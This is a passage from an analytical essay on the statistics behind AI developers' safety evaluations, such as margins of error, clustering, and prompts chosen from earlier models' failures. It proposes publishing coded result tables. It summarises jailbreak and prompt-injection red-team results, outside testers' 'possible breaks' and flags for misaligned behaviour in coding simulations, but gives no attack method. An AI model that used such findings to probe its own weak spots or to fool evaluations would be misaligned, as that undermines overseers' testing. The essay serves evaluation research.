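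The least favourable prior for the claim that the rate is below 1% puts 80% of the probability at 0.1% and 20% just above 1%. The clean result makes a rate above 1% very unlikely, so confidence in the claim rises to 99.8%. The least favourable prior for the claim that the rate is below 0.1% puts 80% just below 0.1% and 20% just above it. The clean result is equally likely at both rates, so confidence stays at 80%.

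The two claims need different priors, an example of the point in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) that no prior is conservative for every claim. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to tests that may not be independent.

The Bayesian reply is a convincing argument for openness, but a prior does not make a small test more informative. If reasonable priors lead to different decisions about releasing a model, the red team needs more scenarios, stronger attacks or direct estimates of small probabilities.

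## What AI developers' evaluation reports state and leave out

Most people who want to know how safe a new AI model is depend on its developer's account of the tests, which is published in a system card that accompanies the model's release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared two days apart in early September 2026. These cards are one generation old, because both companies released successors in November, described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

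Both cards quantify uncertainty more often than academic papers do. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025), the review that Arawjo cites, found that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test. Anthropic gives a margin for nearly every rate in its tables of single requests, and OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for its tests with a fixed set of jailbreaks. But readers also need to know what these margins cover.

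### How the two companies describe their tests

Anthropic tests single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. It also runs longer conversations in which another AI model plays a user who gradually steers the conversation towards harm. Company experts write a persona, objectives and tactics for each simulated user. A new set on influence operations, such as networks of fake citizens, has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each.

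OpenAI uses conversations that resemble difficult cases from real use, a fixed set of jailbreaks written by AI attackers, and other attackers that adapt to the model's answers over several turns. The table covers two tests from each card. "Not given" means that the test's description lacks that detail. For its methods, the Fable 5.1 card also refers readers to Anthropic's earlier card for Claude Opus 5.

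| Test | Prompts and scenarios | How chosen | Responses per prompt | Raters and their agreement | Interval | Same prompts for every model? | Item-level results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1: single harmful requests | 16 policy areas, 7 languages; prompt count not given | Harmful requests or clear policy violations; authors not given | Not given | Not given | ±, not defined | Implied | None |
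| Fable 5.1: influence operations | 16 scenarios | Company experts wrote the scenarios | 10 conversations per scenario | A rubric; rater and agreement not given | Not described | Same scenarios, but the user's messages vary | None |
| GPT-6 Astra: fixed jailbreaks | 3 kinds of risk; prompt count not given | AI attackers wrote them to break earlier GPT models | Not given | Not given | 95%; method not given | Yes | None |
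| GPT-6 Astra: challenging conversations | Not given | Cases that earlier models handled badly | Not given | OpenAI's policies; rater and agreement not given | Not described | Implied | None |

The counts given for the influence operations test let a reader work out a range for the standard error without seeing any conversation. Suppose that a model behaved appropriately in 90% of the 160 conversations. If the conversations were independent, the standard error would be √(0.90 × 0.10/160), or 2.4 percentage points. If all ten conversations in each scenario had the same result, there would be only 16 independent results and the standard error would be 7.5 points. The true standard error is probably between these two values.

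### The margin on one safety figure

The main safety figure for Fable 5.1 is a harmless response rate of 94.67% (± 0.73%) on single harmful requests. Anthropic measured this rate through its API, without the safety instructions it adds on its consumer site, claude.ai. Neither the table nor the surrounding text defines the ±.

Judging by the child safety results, the ± must be wider than one standard error. Fable 5.1 has harmless rates of 99.90% (± 0.15%) through the API and 99.98% (± 0.05%) on claude.ai, so its harmful rates are 0.10% and 0.02%, each smaller than its margin. With k harmful responses out of n, and k small, the standard error is about √k/n, which can't exceed the harmful rate of k/n. Clustering doesn't change this, because the clustered standard error is only about k/n even when all the harmful responses are in one cluster.

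The figures 99.98% and ± 0.05% fit well with a 95% margin of 1.96 standard errors, since one harmful response in 4,200 would produce them after rounding. A weakness of this margin is that the interval extends above 100%. The Wilson interval for the same result would run from 99.87% to just under 100%.

If the ± is a 95% margin throughout, a reader can calculate how many independent responses would produce each one:

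| Model and setting | Harmless rate | Published margin | Independent responses implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, API | 94.67% | 0.73 | 3,600 |
| Opus 5, API | 96.34% | 0.16 | 53,000 |
| Sonnet 5, API | 96.67% | 0.15 | 55,000 |
| Fable 5, API | 96.94% | 0.21 | 26,000 |
| Mythos 5, API | 97.09% | 0.20 | 27,000 |
| Fable 5.1, claude.ai | 99.53% | 0.08 | 28,000 |

Three of the six are close to 27,000. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 have about twice as many. Anthropic pools the results from both settings when users can turn extended thinking on or off, which may explain the doubling. Fable 5.1's main result is the exception, with a margin 2.7 times as wide as 27,000 independent responses would give.

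One possible explanation is that Anthropic used fewer prompts for this run, although the margins for suicide and self-harm don't suggest a smaller run (0.34 for Fable 5.1 and 0.30 for Fable 5, at almost the same harmless rate). The margins may also allow for clustering, which would matter more if Fable 5.1's failures were concentrated in a few clusters. Or the figure may be a misprint. Readers could tell which explanation is right if Anthropic published the number of prompts and the one-line formula for the margins.

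A reader can therefore compute only some of the relevant standard errors:

| Standard error | Value, in percentage points | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Published margin divided by 1.96 | 0.37 | Nothing, if the ± is a 95% margin |
| For a repeat with the same prompts and raters | Unknown | Several responses to each prompt |
| Clustered by groups of related prompts | Unknown | Results for each group |
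| For a different set of raters | Unknown | Verdicts from several raters |
| Difference from Opus 5, treated as unrelated samples | 0.38 | Nothing, if the ± is a 95% margin |
| Difference from Opus 5, prompt by prompt | Unknown | Results of both models on each prompt |

The seven languages are one possible source of clustering. If Anthropic translated each request into every language, and verdicts on any two versions of a request have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 6 × 0.5 = 4. A margin of error calculated as if the versions were independent would then have to double, so Fable 5's ± 0.21 would become ± 0.42.

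### Whether Fable 5.1 is less safe than Opus 5

Fable 5.1 scored 1.67 points lower than Opus 5. Combining their margins of error as if the two samples were independent gives a 95% interval of 0.9 to 2.4 points for the gap. If both models answered the same prompts, a paired comparison would probably be more precise.

Anthropic reports that most of the gap comes from requests about illegal substances, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence, so the gap is uneven across policy areas. If the 16 areas have equal weight, and illegal substances account for 60% of the gap and the other two areas for 20% each, clustering by policy area gives a standard error of 1.0 points and an interval from −0.3 to 3.7.

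This wider interval would be right for a claim about harms in general. But the areas come from Anthropic's usage policy, and if they are all the areas the company cares about, the narrower interval is the better starting point for a claim about them. Anthropic could support both claims by publishing each model's rate and number of prompts in each area.

The grading may also contribute to the gap. Anthropic says its grading is deliberately conservative and flagged many responses for including procedural detail, even though they actively discouraged drug use. In one case, Fable 5.1 refused to name an injection dose but then described how to make the injection safer. If the two models were equally harmful, a false-alarm rate 1.7 points higher for Fable 5.1 would explain the whole difference. Trusted human verdicts on a sample of each model's responses would show whether this happened.

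Anthropic deserves credit for being open about the conservative grading, and it had already found a practical remedy. On claude.ai, where the model gets safety instructions, Fable 5.1's harmless rate was 99.53%, compared with 98.54% for Opus 5. The order of the two models therefore depends on the setting. The first comparison is more relevant to a developer building on the API, and the second to a parent whose adult child uses claude.ai.

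### "Within the margin of error"

In the longer conversations about child safety, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately 84% of the time (± 6%) through the API and Mythos 5 did so 89% of the time (± 5%). Anthropic says these results are within the margin of error of recent models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 uses the same phrase for a slightly lower result on election integrity.

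The phrase is correct, but it does not show that nothing changed. If the margins are 95% margins from independent samples, the interval for the drop in child safety runs from −3 to 13 points. The data are compatible with a slight improvement or with a 13-point drop, which would surely worry Anthropic. To show that two models are about equally safe, a developer has to decide in advance on the largest acceptable drop and then show that the whole interval lies below it.

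Perfect scores come with no margin of error. Fable 5.1 scored 100% in the child safety conversations on claude.ai. The six-point margin on the API score is consistent with a test of about 140 conversations. If the claude.ai test was the same size and the conversations were independent, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be about 2%.

Reporting a large number of tasks doesn't always show whether a difference between models could be due to chance. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's safety overview gives the number of tasks but not the number of flags. If there were 10 flags for Astra and 20 for Sol, two equally well-aligned models would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. If there were 100 and 200,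 the gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

### Tests built from earlier models' failures

OpenAI built its challenging conversations around cases that its existing models handled badly, and its AI attackers wrote the fixed jailbreaks to defeat earlier GPT models. The company warns that results on these tests do not represent ordinary use. It also says that the lower refusal rates of GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol on the jailbreaks are to be expected.

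A new model exactly as safe as its predecessor would usually look better on prompts chosen because the predecessor failed on them, just as the 100 kept prompts in the earlier example made one of two equally safe models look ten points worse. Some of Astra's improvement on these tests may therefore come from the choice of prompts. A confidence interval doesn't account for this error, and adding more prompts chosen the same way wouldn't reduce it.

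OpenAI's other tests are better evidence of progress. In the multi-turn tests, the attackers adapt their attacks to each model. OpenAI used different attackers from those in Astra's training. It reports how often the model withstands all n attempts, for various values of n, which makes the number of attempts explicit, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend. Astra did better than earlier models on these tests too.

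Half of the fixed jailbreaks come from an attacker that OpenAI did not use to generate training data, which also makes them a useful check on generalisation. Readers need separate results for the two halves, because an overall refusal rate of 95% could mean 95% on both, or 99% on the familiar attacker's prompts and 91% on the new attacker's. Even separate results would sample only one of the new attackers that Astra might face.

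OpenAI reports that robustness to malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other material rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, averaged over queries to the model. The failure rate per query therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of 18. How much this protects against a persistent attacker depends on whether the remaining failures are spread evenly across attacks or concentrated in a few, which only separate results for each attack would show.

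### Results that change from card to card

OpenAI advises readers not to compare scores directly with those in earlier cards, because policies, graders and data change. Anthropic likewise notes that results for its older models differ from those in previous cards because of routine updates to the tests.

When developers change a test, they can keep results comparable across models by rerunning it on the older ones. Anthropic did this for a test of resistance to cyberattack requests. It removed two tasks, added seven, upgraded the grader for one kind of cheating, and reran the test eight times each on Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

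Giving each prompt a code that stays the same from year to year would also help, and would be easier. If 800 of 1,000 prompts appeared in both this year's and last year's tests, an analyst could identify those 800 and compare models on them, or use item response theory to put all the results on one scale. Both tests would need the same grader, or the new grader would have to rescore the old responses.

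Model versions need codes for the same reason. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an independent biology assessment of OpenAI's November model. With the separate safety classifiers turned off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. Versions with the full production safeguards refused throughout. A table that listed all these versions as "GPT-6.2 Astra" would make the differences between them look like inconsistency in a single model.

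The second result is also weaker evidence than the first about requests that SecureBio did not test, because OpenAI supplied the new variant after learning of the failure. The fix may well extend to similar requests, but showing this would require testing a new set of them.

### Small tests with clear counts

Some of the most usable figures in the Anthropic card come from outside testers. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, used an automated attacker to seek information from Fable 5.1 with 100 harmful queries and 100 dual-use queries, which have both legitimate and harmful applications. Anthropic reports that the attacker got useful information for two of the dual-use queries and none of the harmful ones. A reader who treats the queries as independent can calculate an upper limit of 3% on the attacker's success rate for harmful queries and an interval of 0.6% to 7.0% for dual-use ones.

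Another group, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours sending more than 6,500 requests to Fable 5.1. The testers made many attempts at each task, so these requests are not 6,500 separate tests. They reported 11 possible breaks across four tasks. The most informative result is Anthropic's description of what happened in each kind of case, which includes details that a success rate would omit, such as the four cases in which the testers obtained an exploit with the help of a weaker model.

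Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes a similar result from Anthropic's November card. In one scenario of a biology exercise, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the AI model. The 95% Wilson interval is 57% to 93%, and it should probably be wider because participants worked in teams. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic does not make clear what higher number would have triggered stricter safeguards. A precise interval is of little use for a release decision unless the developer has set a threshold.

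### What developers can publish without the prompts

Developers have good reasons not to publish their prompts. People could use a working jailbreak to misuse the model. Public prompts can end up in training data, which is why MLCommons and NIST keep theirs private. Conversations based on real use may contain personal information. Preparing data for release also takes staff time when the schedule is tight. For example, SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, delivered its first findings four days later and its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model on November 17.

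None of these reasons requires a developer to withhold everything. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company publishes with redactions, lists the scope of redaction among the topics on which its safety policy has changed. A similar approach would work for test results, because the statistical models need to know only which ratings share a prompt, a scenario or a rater. They don't need to know what the prompt was. Four kinds of information would help, in increasing order of detail:

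- **Counts.** The number of prompts, responses and harmful verdicts in each scenario would let readers cluster by scenario and calculate upper limits for scenarios with no harm. This might take one page.
- **Shared failures.** For each pair of models, the developer could publish how many prompts drew harm from both, from only the first, from only the second, and from neither. These four numbers are enough for a paired comparison with independent prompts and one verdict per response. In the earlier example with 200 prompts, they turned an inconclusive difference into a significant one.
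- **Variance components.** With these, readers could calculate standard errors for fixed or random raters and scenarios, as in the illustrative test. The developer should publish intervals for the components too.
- **A coded table.** Each prompt, response and rater gets an arbitrary code, and the table lists every verdict. Readers can then fit their own model and check the developer's assumptions.

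When harms are rare, variance components alone are a poor substitute for the table, because they are hard to estimate and don't show the shape of the variation.

The re-analyses by Kotawala, Land and Bikel, and Homan and colleagues all depended on public data this detailed. If a developer published a coded table, outside researchers would do some of this checking at no cost to the developer.

A coded table could show attackers the scenarios where a model is weakest, although Anthropic already names such areas. For the most dangerous subjects, the developer could code the scenarios as well as the prompts, but this would make the results harder to interpret. Details about human raters could identify them if the groups are small, so the developer may have to publish only broad groups or give researchers access under an agreement. The developer also has to remove any code that links a prompt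 to a user's account.

Providing the table would add little expense, because the developer already needs the same verdicts to calculate its published rates. Even 27,000 responses with one verdict each would fit in an ordinary spreadsheet. Collecting the additional data that some analyses need, such as several responses to the same prompt or verdicts from a second rater, would be more expensive. Developers could collect these data for a random subset of prompts and record which prompts were in it.

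The table should come with the definition of harm, the instructions to raters and attackers (or a description of them), and the number of prompts that the team wrote and discarded. To fit a crossed model, a reader then needs one row per rating with these fields:

| Field | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Prompt code, kept from one test to the next | Paired comparisons and a random effect for prompt |
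| Scenario code, with language and type of attack | Clustering and predictions for a left-out scenario |
| Code for the prompt's writer or generator | Generalisation to other writers |
| Model on which the team selected the prompt, if any | Checks for selection against one model |
| Tested model, version and safeguards | Separation of results from different configurations |
| Response number and sampling settings | Separation of differences between prompts from chance variation in responses |
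| Number of attempts and turns allowed | Comparison of attacks with equal budgets |
| Rater code and type, with the version and instructions of any automated judge | Estimates of severity and of bias towards particular models |
| Verdict, including missing and invalid ones | The harm rate and its denominator |
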